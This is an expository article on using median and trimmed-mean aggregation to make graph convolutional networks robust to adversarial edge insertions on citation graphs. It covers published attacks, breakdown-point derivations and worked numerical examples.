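# Median and trimmed-mean aggregation in graph neural networks: robustness to changed edges and the effect on accuracy

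## How a graph neural network combines neighbours, and how added edges mislead it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's own vector with those of its neighbours. This combining step is called aggregation, and in the standard models it is a kind of average. Someone who can attach a few false edges to a node can shift its average a long way and so change the model's prediction.

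Median and trimmed-mean aggregation replace the average with statistics that discard extreme values. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) argues that an edge added by an attacker brings an outlier into the average. The average has the lowest possible breakdown point (the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far), while the median and the trimmed mean have higher ones. By this argument, a GNN that uses either should resist attack better and lose no accuracy on unattacked graphs. The argument depends on what goes into a single aggregation and what an attacker can do to it.

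### Classifying papers by what they cite

Nearly all the experiments in this field test node classification on citation graphs. The nodes are scientific papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper has a feature vector, which records which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains, and a class, which is its topic. The model gets the whole graph, all the feature vectors and the topics of a few papers, and predicts the topics of the rest. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses 20 labelled papers per topic for training. Studies of attacks more often label 10% of the papers for training and another 10% for tuning.

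*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 79.8% for a two-layer network that combines neighbours linked by citations, and 55.9% for one that uses only each node's own features.

Neighbours help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. Heterophily is the tendency of linked nodes to differ in class, as in a network of predators and prey. The usual measure of homophily is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, report 0.804 for the citation graph Cora, 0.802 for Pubmed and 0.736 for Citeseer. If edges were drawn without regard to topic, the fraction would be about one over the number of classes, or 0.14 for Cora's seven topics.

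### One layer, step by step

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the standard GNN, and the one that the median and trimmed mean modify. One of its layers does this:

1. Give every node an edge to itself (a self-loop), so that its own vector counts among its inputs. Write $\mathcal{N}_v$ for the neighbours of node $v$ with $v$ included, and $d_v$ for how many there are.
2. Multiply each node's vector $h_u$ by a matrix $W$. Training sets the entries of $W$, and the whole graph shares them.
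3. Scale the result by the weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, which depends only on the graph.
4. Sum over all $u$ in $\mathcal{N}_v$.
5. Apply a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, usually the one that sets negative numbers to zero.

In one line:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_v} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\; h_u W\Big).$$

(Chen and colleagues write the sum first and the matrix second. For a sum the order makes no difference.)

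Steps 3 and 4 compute a weighted sum. People call it a "weighted mean", but the weights need not add up to one. They do if a node and all its neighbours have the same $d$, because there are then $d$ terms of $1/d$ each. But suppose a hub has 99 neighbours, none of which has any other neighbour. The hub has $d = 100$ and each neighbour has $d = 2$, so the hub's weights add up to $1/100 + 99/\sqrt{200}$, or about 7.0, while each neighbour's add up to $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.57. The size of the output therefore carries some information about degree, which a true mean would discard.

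A single layer mixes in only direct neighbours. By the second layer, the neighbours' vectors already contain information from their own neighbours, so the prediction for a node depends only on what is within two hops of it. Networks usually have two layers. The last layer uses a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities, instead of $\sigma$.

### What an attacker may change

A structural attack changes the graph's edges, but not the features, to cause wrong predictions. These attacks differ in several ways that matter a lot for interpreting results.

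One difference between attacks is timing. An evasion attack alters the graph after training, leaving $W$ unchanged, while a poisoning attack alters it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Researchers disagree about which is more realistic. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, favour poisoning because in this task the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training, and the model is retrained when the graph changes. Chen and colleagues concentrate on evasion and call it the more practical threat.

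Some attacks aim to get one chosen node misclassified, and others to lower accuracy over the whole graph. A direct attack on a single node changes that node's own edges, while an indirect attack changes only edges elsewhere, which affect the node through the second hop. Direct attacks are far stronger. When Zügner and colleagues attacked chosen papers in the graph Cora-ML, altering words as well as edges, the share that a retrained GCN still classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% under direct attack, but only to 67% under indirect attack.

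Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A transfer attack is computed on one model, often an undefended GCN, and then applied to another. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended model, with full knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, since a stronger one may exist, and that the bound from a transfer attack can be very loose. They grant that transfer attacks still matter for security, because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model.

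Every attack has a budget, the number or share of edges it may change. The budget is typically a few percent of all edges for attacks on the whole graph, and a small fixed number or one based on the node's degree for attacks on a single node. Zügner and colleagues allowed the degree plus two, which is enough to leave the target with more false neighbours than real ones.

Three attack algorithms come up again and again.

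Nettack, from the same 2018 paper, targets one node and looks for the changes that most raise the score of its highest-scoring wrong class relative to the right class. It makes these changes greedily, one at a time, and computes the scores on a GCN with the nonlinearity removed.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a poisoning attack on the whole graph that maximises the model's loss after training. Metattack treats the edges as hyperparameters, differentiates through the training of a surrogate model, and adds or removes the edge it estimates will increase that loss the most.

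*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses projected gradient descent to choose which edges to change. The attack gives every possible edge change a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together to increase the classification loss summed over nodes. After each step, it brings the total of the values back within the budget. It then treats the values as probabilities, samples several sets of edge changes, and keeps the set within the budget that increases the loss most.

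### Four small graphs with few neighbours

Chen and colleagues tested on four citation graphs, and most of the related work uses some of the same ones. Following Zügner and colleagues, they kept only the largest connected piece of each graph. Kipf and Welling used the full graphs, in which Cora has 2,708 papers and Citeseer has 3,327, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those measured on the largest pieces. The average degree of a graph is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, because each edge has two ends.

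| Graph | Papers | Citation links | Word features | Topics | Average degree | Inputs per aggregation, with self-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

(Chen and colleagues print 2,100 papers for Citeseer, where Zhu and colleagues and Zügner and Günnemann give 2,110. The average degree is 3.5 either way.)

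So an average aggregation has about five inputs, including the node itself. Most nodes have fewer, because degrees in such graphs are very uneven and a few heavily cited papers pull the average up. The smallest aggregations have two inputs, the node and a single neighbour. Even a budget of one edge is therefore significant, since one false neighbour makes up about a sixth of the inputs in an average aggregation and a third in the smallest.

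### Why a false neighbour acts as an outlier

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Follow one entry of the vectors after step 2, and suppose that positive values of it speak for the correct topic. The target's own value is 1.0 and its four neighbours have 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8. If all five nodes have $d = 5$, every weight is 1/5 and the output is 0.96. An attacker now adds an edge to a paper on a different topic whose value is −4 and which had one neighbour before. The target's $d$ rises to 6, the newcomer's to 3, and the output becomes

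$$\frac{1.0}{6} + \frac{0.9+1.1+1.0+0.8}{\sqrt{30}} - \frac{4}{\sqrt{18}} \approx -0.08.$$

The one added edge has changed the sign of the output. The median of the same six values is 0.95, which is the appeal of using the median. Deleting one of the original edges has a much smaller effect because the remaining values are still close together. The output is 0.92 without the lowest neighbour and 0.85 without the highest.

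The GCN's weights also make a false neighbour more harmful when it has few neighbours of its own. If the false neighbour had started with twenty neighbours instead of one, its weight would be 0.09 instead of 0.24 and the output would stay at 0.51. Attack algorithms exploit this. In the single-edge attacks that Zhu and colleagues plotted, the new edges tended to connect the target to nodes of low degree.

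In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) observed that the attacks available at the time favoured adding edges over removing them, and tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. They measured the similarity of two papers with the Jaccard score, which is the number of words that occur in both papers divided by the number that occur in at least one. In one of their examples, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours by removing a link to a paper with a score of 0.113 and adding links to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

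Later counts also show that attacks mostly add edges, though less so as budgets grow. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that Metattack, with a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora, added 226 edges and deleted 27. With a budget of 25% it added 981 and deleted 287, so the share of additions fell from 89% to 77%. Zhu and colleagues collected 424 successful one-edge Nettack attacks on Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer. All but one were additions, and all 424 lowered the graph's homophily. They also proved, for a simplified linear network on a homophilous graph, that only changes that lower homophily can raise the attacker's objective.

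Chen and colleagues tried every possible one-edge change at every node of two graphs, Cora and Citeseer, against a trained GCN. Adding an edge could change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes in Cora and 84.7% in Citeseer, while deleting one could do so for only about 14% in either graph. Wherever deleting an edge could change a node's prediction, adding one could too.

A newer benchmark produced much lower figures than those 80% results. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested several evasion attacks with a budget of one edge against a tuned GCN, and the most successful misled it on 32% of targets in Cora and 35% in Citeseer. Besides the tuning, the two experiments differ in how they chose edges and which nodes they counted. Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively with access to the trained model and counted all nodes. The attacks in the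 newer benchmark used stand-in models, and its targets deliberately included the nodes with the highest degrees and the most confident predictions. The 80% figures are probably close to a true worst case, and the lower figures to what an outsider could achieve. Neither result casts doubt on adding edges being the more effective attack.

The outlier account has gaps, because crossing a class boundary is not enough to make an edge harmful. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a baseline that knows all the true topics, adds random links between topics and deletes random links within them. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, the baseline raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, and Metattack raised it to 24.5%. The choice of dissimilar node evidently matters, but they could not say what distinguished the damaging choices.

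The idea that one bad value drags the average also fits poisoning attacks poorly. Zügner and Günnemann took a GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph and ran it on a version in which Metattack had altered a quarter of the edges. Its accuracy dropped only from 85% to 83%. Weights learned from the altered graph reached only about 50%, even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore does most of its harm by damaging what the model learns, and very little by corrupting the sums at prediction time. The idea best fits direct evasion attacks on single nodes, which is the case Chen and colleagues set out to explain.

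The false neighbour is an outlier only by degree, since it is a real paper from the same graph with an ordinary word list. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the false neighbours share no words with the target, but even the genuine neighbour that Nettack disconnected shares few. Only about a ninth of the words found in either that neighbour or the target occur in both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no node has an infinite value, but argue that a rather different value is enough to cause the damage.

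## The breakdown point, and why the weighted mean has the lowest one

It is hard to say in general how different a false neighbour must be before it counts as an outlier. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem as statisticians usually do, by letting the bad values be as extreme as possible and counting how many it takes to push the result to infinity. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad values that can do this. The idea goes back to Hodges in 1967 and Hampel in 1968, according to Zuo (2020), in *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median*, and Donoho and Huber introduced two versions for finite samples in 1983. The two versions give different values.

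### Adding inputs and replacing them

Let $X$ be a set of $n$ clean inputs and $f$ an aggregation. The inputs can be single numbers, because the aggregations considered here treat each vector entry separately.

In the addition version, which Chen and colleagues use, the attacker puts a set $Y$ of $m$ arbitrary inputs beside the clean ones:

$$\epsilon_{\text{add}}(f,X)=\min_m\Big\{\frac{m}{n+m}\;:\;\sup_{|Y|=m}|f(X\cup Y)-f(X)|=\infty\Big\}.$$

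The supremum (sup) is the upper limit of the shift over all possible choices of $Y$. In the replacement version the attacker overwrites $m$ of the $n$ inputs instead, which gives a set $X'$ of the same size:

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}}(f,X)=\min_m\Big\{\frac{m}{n}\;:\;\sup_{X'}|f(X')-f(X)|=\infty\Big\}.$$

This is the version in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020), which proposed a robust aggregation for GNNs a year before Chen and colleagues did.

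One bad value is enough to ruin the ordinary mean of five numbers, whether it is added to them or replaces one of them. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/6 by addition and 1/5 by replacement. For $n$ inputs, it is $1/(n+1)$ by addition and $1/n$ by replacement. The median of five numbers has a breakdown point of 1/2 by addition and 3/5 by replacement.

Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, explains how the two versions are related. Replacing $m$ of $n$ inputs is the same as dropping $m$ of them and then adding $m$ bad ones to the $n-m$ that remain. The two versions therefore converge as $n$ grows, and Serfling jokingly pardons authors who have compared one estimator's addition figure with another's replacement figure. Such comparisons are fair for large samples, but with the five inputs of an average citation-graph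 aggregation, the gap between 1/2 and 3/5 is not negligible.

*Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses a third definition, the largest fraction of bad inputs that an estimator can withstand, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0 at any sample size. Chen and colleagues describe the breakdown point this way in their text, although their formula gives the smallest fraction that breaks the estimator. A reader may therefore find the mean's breakdown point given as 0, $1/n$ or $1/(n+1)$, all of which mean that it cannot withstand a single bad input.

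### One added input is enough

The result holds for any weighted mean with positive weights, including the GCN's aggregation, whose weights depend on degree and need not add up to one.

Before the attack, the output is $A=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i$. The attacker adds one input $y$, which gets some weight $w>0$. The other weights may change too (in a GCN they shrink, because the target's degree has gone up), so call them $w'_i$. None of the weights depends on the value of $y$. The new output is

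$$A'+wy, \qquad\text{where}\quad A'=\sum_{i=1}^n w'_i x_i.$$

Because $A'$ is fixed and finite, the attacker can make the output equal any target $T$ by choosing $y=(T-A')/w$. Since $T$ can be arbitrarily far from $A$, the shift has no limit and $m=1$ suffices. The breakdown point is therefore $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible for any aggregation, because the attacker must add at least one value to change the output.

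In the earlier example of a target with five inputs, $A'$ is 0.86 and $w$ is 0.24. A false neighbour with a value of −46 would put the output at about −10, and a value a hundred times larger would put it near −1,000. A smaller weight only means the attacker needs a more extreme value. The proof also covers plain sums, which some GNNs use.

The fraction $1/(n+1)$ can mislead when one compares nodes, because an attacker's budget is a number of edges. One added edge is enough to break down the mean both at a paper with a single neighbour (two inputs, counting itself) and at a hub with 100 inputs. The fraction is 1/3 for the paper and 1/101 for the hub, which makes the mean look most robust at the smallest nodes.

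The highest possible breakdown point is 1/2 in the addition version. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody can tell false inputs from true ones once the false ones are in the majority. There is a short proof for any estimator that moves with its data, meaning that adding $b$ to every input adds $b$ to the result. Given $n$ clean inputs, the attacker can add a copy of them shifted up by $b$ or a copy shifted down by $b$. The first combined set is the second one moved up by $b$, so the two results differ by exactly $b$, and at least one of them is $b/2$ or more away from the clean result. Since $b$ can be any size, $n$ added inputs always suffice, and $n/(n+n)=1/2$. The bound doesn't hold without the condition on the estimator, because an aggregation that always outputs zero is useless but never breaks down.

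### Deleted edges and attacks from two hops away

Deleting edges cannot break a weighted mean. The self-loop always stays, so at least one input is left, and there are only finitely many ways to remove the others, each of which leaves a finite sum. In a GCN no weight exceeds one, so the output cannot exceed the sum of the original inputs' absolute values.

Chen and colleagues infer that adding edges can change the output more than deleting them, and suggest that this is why attackers prefer to add. The inference is a little hasty, because a finite shift can still be large. A better reason comes from the formulas for an ordinary mean $\mu$ of $n$ inputs. Deleting an input $x$ shifts the mean by $(\mu-x)/(n-1)$, and adding an input $y$ shifts it by $(y-\mu)/(n+1)$. Since $n-1$ is smaller than $n+1$, adding has the larger effect only if $y$ is further from the mean than $x$. The deleted $x$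 belongs to a real neighbour, which in a homophilous graph usually resembles the rest, while the added $y$ can come from anywhere in the graph. For an average paper in Cora, an attacker can choose from about four edges to delete and about 2,480 to add. Geisler and colleagues also found in their experiments that injecting a few outliers did more harm than removing the same number of good edges.

An indirect attack leaves the target's own edges unchanged. Suppose the attacker adds an edge connecting a neighbour $u$ of the target $v$ to an unrelated paper $z$.

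1. In the first layer, $z$ enters the sum for $u$ and can move it without limit.
2. The nonlinear function then sets negative entries to zero, which contains some of the damage. Entries that $z$ has pushed upwards pass through.
3. In the second layer, the damaged vector of $u$ is one of the inputs of $v$. It has a positive weight, so the proof above applies again and the output for $v$ has no limit either.

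Chen and colleagues call this process "cascading failures". As they note, $v$ has the same number of inputs before and after the attack. Only the value of one input has changed. Their formal definition is for added inputs, so it does not quite cover this case, but the version for replaced inputs does.

The second layer also makes direct attacks more effective. In that layer, one added edge gives the target two bad inputs: the false neighbour's vector and the target's own vector, which the first layer has already damaged.

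The breakdown point does not reflect the fact that indirect attacks are weaker. If $u$ and $v$ both have $d=5$ after the attack, $v$ receives only a fifth of the shift in $u$, but if the shift in $u$ is unbounded, so is the shift in $v$. In practice this reduction is considerable, which is consistent with the much weaker effect of indirect attacks in the experiments by Zügner and colleagues.

Tang and Phillips (2016), in *The Robustness of Estimator Composition*, proved that, under mild conditions, the breakdown points of estimators multiply when one estimator works on the outputs of another. Two stages with breakdown points of one half therefore have a combined breakdown point of one quarter, and the combined point shrinks exponentially with the number of stages. The theorem assumes that the first stage works on separate groups of data. Neighbourhoods in a graph overlap, so a single bad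 paper can enter the sums of several of the target's neighbours, and the theorem does not carry over directly to a GNN.

### Trying every single edge

None of this shows how far one edge moves the prediction of a real GCN. Chen and colleagues tested that exhaustively for single-edge changes on Cora and Citeseer, and found that adding an edge did far more damage than deleting one. On Cora, the test covered about 6.2 million combinations of target node and edge change. This search finds the exact worst case, at least for changes to the target's own edges, while Nettack and similar algorithms only approximate it.

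They also looked at two properties that earlier work had linked to robustness: the target's degree and its purity, which is the share of nodes within two hops that have the same class. Most of the nodes whose predicted class changed had high degree and high purity. One paper in Cora had a degree of 12 and a purity of 1, yet a single added edge changed its prediction.

As the theory predicts, adding edges did more harm than deleting them, but the sizes of the effects did not match the theory. If false neighbours could have any value, one added edge would be enough to change any prediction, yet the predictions for a fifth of the papers in Cora did not change with any of the available false neighbours. Deleting edges cannot cause breakdown, but it still changed about one prediction in seven.

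The test counted any change of predicted class as a success, even at papers that the GCN had already misclassified, so not every success is a new error. It also covered only the GCN. It shows that GCNs are fragile, but attributing this to the weighted mean would require a comparison with networks that aggregate differently.

### The argument for a different aggregation

Put in order, the case that Chen and colleagues make is this:

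1. Each edge that an attacker adds to a node puts one more vector into that node's aggregation.
2. Attackers tend to choose nodes with dissimilar features, so the new vector is an outlier among those of the true neighbours.
3. The GCN aggregates with a weighted mean, which has the lowest possible breakdown point, so a single outlier can change the output dramatically.
4. Each layer aggregates the outputs of the layer before it, so the damage spreads, and a network built on a non-robust aggregation tends to be non-robust as a whole.
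5. An aggregation with a higher breakdown point makes the network more robust.
6. The median and the trimmed mean have higher breakdown points, and they do not reduce accuracy on unattacked graphs.
7. Therefore, use an aggregation with a high breakdown point.

The first premise is true by construction, and the proof above covers the breakdown point in the third. The second rests on the observation by Wu and colleagues that attacks favour dissimilar nodes. The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is open to several objections. It does not follow from the fourth, because strengthening a part that makes the whole network weak need not make the network strong. Chen and colleagues rely on experiments for both the fifth and sixth premises.

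### When outliers have a limited size

The proof requires unbounded values, but the values in a citation graph are bounded. Cora's features are zeros and ones, so after multiplication by the trained matrix $W$, no entry can exceed the sum of the absolute values in one column of $W$. Under a literal reading of the breakdown point, no added edge in Cora can break any of these aggregations, so the mean is as safe as the median.

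Chen and colleagues concede that real values are finite, but think a value rather different from the others can still do enough harm. Their evidence is the single-edge test, in which every false neighbour was a real paper with ordinary features. Geisler and colleagues also concede that real values are finite. They treat unlimited outliers as a worst case, and expect a strong attacker to pick nodes with very different vectors.

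They ran a Nettack evasion attack on a single node and plotted the inputs of its last aggregation. The false neighbours formed a tight cluster away from the true ones. Once the false neighbours made up about 25% of the inputs, the output had left the convex hull of the clean points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They also drew 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and placed outliers first at a distance of 1,000 and then at a distance of 10. They concluded from this that robust estimators typically have the smaller error for nearby outliers too. This supports using the breakdown point as a rough guide, though an average aggregation in a citation graph has only about a tenth as many points.

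A more direct way to deal with limited outliers is to measure the maximum bias, which is the largest shift that a given fraction $\epsilon$ of corrupted inputs can cause. For a clean distribution $D$ and an arbitrary distribution $H$ of bad values, it is

$$B(\epsilon)=\sup_H\big|f(D)-f\big((1-\epsilon)D+\epsilon H\big)\big|.$$

The breakdown point is the smallest $\epsilon$ at which $B(\epsilon)$ becomes infinite. The curve also gives the possible damage at every smaller fraction. *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) defines the same two measures for finite samples with added inputs. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, trace the curve to a 1964 paper by Huber and remark that people usually neglect it because it is so hard to derive. Huber's paper also shows that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all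 estimators of a distribution's centre that move with the data, which is a stronger reason to use it than its breakdown point.

For a mean with unlimited outliers the curve adds nothing, since $B(\epsilon)$ is infinite for every $\epsilon$ above zero. With a limit it becomes informative. Take the five clean values from the earlier example (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1) and allow false neighbours any value between −4 and 4. The largest possible shifts of the plain mean and the median are then:

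| False neighbours added | Share of all inputs | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.86 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.48 | 2.60 |

False neighbours distort the mean from the first one onward. The median barely moves until half the inputs are false, because the clean values are close together. After that, it does slightly worse than the mean.

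In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) measure robustness by the smallest fraction of replaced inputs that moves an estimate by a chosen amount $\eta$. The classical breakdown point, which they consider "very pessimistic", is the limit as $\eta$ goes to infinity. For a classifier, the natural choice of $\eta$ is the shift that changes the predicted class. Suppose that a negative output in the example means the wrong topic. Counting added inputs instead of replaced ones, it takes two false neighbours to make the plain mean negative and five to make the median negative. The GCN's weighted sum needed only one, because the added neighbour had few neighbours of its own and therefore a high weight. These weights do not change the breakdown point, but they affect how much harm a false neighbour can do in practice.

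## The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean as graph layers

Chen and colleagues replace only the weighted sum in the GCN. For each vector entry, their layers sort the values from the node and its neighbours. MedianGCN keeps the middle value, and TrimmedGCN drops the values at both ends and averages the rest.

Let $h_1\le h_2\le\dots\le h_n$ be the sorted values of one entry, where $n$ counts the node itself, its true neighbours and any false ones. The median is

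$$a=\begin{cases}h_{(n+1)/2} & n \text{ odd}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big(h_{n/2}+h_{n/2+1}\big) & n \text{ even.}\end{cases}$$

The trimmed mean depends on a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5. It removes the $k=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor$ lowest values and the $k$ highest, where the brackets mean rounding down, and averages the others:

$$a=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}h_i .$$

The trimmed mean is the plain mean when $\alpha=0$ and the median when $\alpha$ is close to 0.5. Neither formula contains the GCN's degree-based weights, so all inputs count equally.

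The layer computes each entry of the vector separately. Chen and colleagues used hidden vectors with 64 entries, so the first layer of MedianGCN takes 64 medians at each node. Different entries can come from different neighbours, so the combined vector may not match the vector of any paper in the graph.

### Adding outliers one at a time

Suppose a node's five clean inputs are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker adds false neighbours with the value −5.

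| Outliers added | Inputs in total | Plain mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.71 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.25 | −1.03 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 9 | −1.67 | −1.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | −2.00 | −2.05 | −2.10 |

With one outlier, the trimmed mean drops the −5 at one end and the harmless 1.2 at the other, leaving an average of 0.95. With two outliers there are seven inputs, and 20% of seven is 1.4, which rounds down to one. The trimmed mean therefore drops only one value from each end, and the remaining −5 pulls the average below zero.

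Each added outlier moves the middle of the sorted list down by half a place, so the median shifts from one clean value towards the next. The size of the outliers doesn't affect the median until there are five of them, so changing them from −5 to −5,000 would change the median only in the last row.

Liu and Roberts (2026) use the same property in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, where some repeated evaluations of a function fail and return a wrong value. If each evaluation succeeds with a probability above one half, the probability that the median recovers the true value approaches one exponentially fast as the number of evaluations grows, however large the failed values are. The error bound for the mean grows with the failed value. Their successful evaluations all return the same number, whereas true neighbours differ from one another, which is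 why the median in the table drifts from 1.0.

### Deriving the two breakdown points

If $m$ outliers join $n$ clean inputs and $m<n$, the median stays between the smallest and the largest clean input. An attacker shifts the median most by putting all the outliers on the same side, say below the clean values. The outliers then fill places 1 to $m$ of the sorted list. Because the clean values form a majority, the middle of the list lies at place $m+1$ or higher, where the values are clean. If the total is even, $n$ exceeds $m$ by at least two, so both middle places hold clean values. The same reasoning applies when the outliers are above the clean values.

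With $m=n$ the list has $2n$ places, and the median is the average of the values in places $n$ and $n+1$. Place $n$ now holds an outlier, so the median goes to infinity as the outlier does. The breakdown point for added inputs is therefore $n/(n+n)=1/2$ at every $n$, the highest possible value. The last row of the table shows this case, where the median is halfway between −5 and 0.8.

For the trimmed mean, the replacement version is simpler because $n$ stays fixed. If the attacker overwrites at most $k=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor$ inputs, no more than $k$ bad values can lie below the smallest clean one, and no more than $k$ above the largest. Trimming removes $k$ values from each end, so everything that remains is within the clean range, and so is its average. If the attacker overwrites $k+1$ inputs and pushes them all the same way, one of them survives the trimming with a weight of $1/(n-2k)$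 and can take the average anywhere. The breakdown point is

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}}=\frac{\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1}{n},$$

which is 2/5 for five inputs and $\alpha=0.2$.

When the attacker adds inputs, the number that the layer trims can grow as well. Let $n$ count only the clean inputs. The trimmed mean then withstands $m$ outliers as long as $m\le\alpha(n+m)$, or $m\le\alpha n/(1-\alpha)$. The smallest number that breaks it is

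$$m=\Big\lfloor\frac{\alpha n}{1-\alpha}\Big\rfloor+1 .$$

In the example this gives two outliers, and a breakdown point of 2/7. Both versions approach $\alpha$ as $n$ grows.

Chen and colleagues give a breakdown point of 1/2 for the median and $(\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1)/n$ for the trimmed mean. Their $n$ includes the false neighbours, so the formula is also correct for added inputs. A reader can easily mistake $n$ for the number of clean inputs. With five clean inputs and $\alpha=0.45$, the formula then gives 3/5, which is the breakdown point for replaced inputs. The median of five inputs has the same replacement value, so the trimmed mean is not more robust here, even though 3/5 is above the ceiling of 1/2 for added inputs.

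Neither breakdown point limits the error more tightly than to the range of the clean inputs. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, use a finer bound for combining the predictions of several models when up to $f$ of the $n$ predictions are corrupt. For a trimmed mean that removes $f$ values from each end, the squared distance from the average of the clean inputs is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the clean inputs, with

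$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big).$$

With 50 inputs, 5 of them corrupt, the error cannot exceed 0.92 standard deviations. Knowing only that the output stays within the clean range gives a much looser bound of 6.6 standard deviations, since one of 45 clean values can be that far from their average. With five inputs, one of them corrupt, the two bounds are 1.63 and 1.73. Neighbourhoods in citation graphs are usually about this small, so the first bound improves little on the second there.

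### Rounding in small neighbourhoods

If $\alpha n$ is below 1, the layer trims nothing and the trimmed mean equals the plain mean. This happens for sets of up to four inputs when $\alpha=0.2$, and up to nine when $\alpha=0.1$. A paper with two neighbours has three inputs. One false edge makes four, so a 20% trimmed mean still removes nothing and the outlier has its full effect. With three neighbours, a false edge raises the number of inputs from four to five, which is just enough for the layer to trim the outlier.

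The number of added outliers needed to break each aggregation therefore depends a lot on the size of the neighbourhood:

| Clean inputs, with self-loop | Plain mean | 20% trimmed mean | 45% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 26 | 82 | 100 |

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.45 in their experiments "to balance the accuracy and robustness". At that value, the layer removes two inputs from each end of a set of five or six, and the average of what remains is the median. In general, the trimmed mean equals the median for odd $n$ up to $1/(1-2\alpha)$ and for even $n$ up to $2/(1-2\alpha)$, which are 10 and 20 for $\alpha=0.45$. The two first differ at 11 inputs, where the trimmed mean averages the middle three. At a hub with 100 inputs, it averages the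 middle ten.

So the median column in the table of outliers would be the same for a 45% trimmed mean. Since most aggregations in Cora have no more than ten inputs, the formulas for TrimmedGCN and MedianGCN agree at most nodes. As expected, the clean accuracies Chen and colleagues report for the two differ by at most 0.8 percentage points on all four graphs. Their results for the trimmed mean are close to a second run of the median and provide little evidence about milder trimming. A trimmed mean of five values keeps more than the middle one only if $\alpha$ is below 0.4.

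### Medians before they were a defence

Chen and colleagues were not the first to put medians into a GNN, and they credit two earlier papers. In *Median activation functions for graph neural networks*, Ruiz, Gama and colleagues (2018) wanted more expressive networks and did not consider attacks. Their layer first applies an ordinary linear filter, which computes a weighted sum over each node's surroundings. It then applies a nonlinear step based on medians, instead of setting negative numbers to zero as other networks do. This step adds up, with learned weights, the node's own value, the median over the node and its direct neighbours, and possibly medians over wider neighbourhoods.

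One of their tests was to identify the node that started a simulated diffusion in a social network. On a Twitter network with 237 nodes, the standard activation function identified the source in 62.1% of cases, and medians over direct neighbours in 97.6%. Using medians increased the convolutional layer's parameters only from 160 to 162. A longer paper, *Invariance-Preserving Localized Activation Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and colleagues, 2019), added a version with maxima and proved that how the nodes are numbered does not affect the results.

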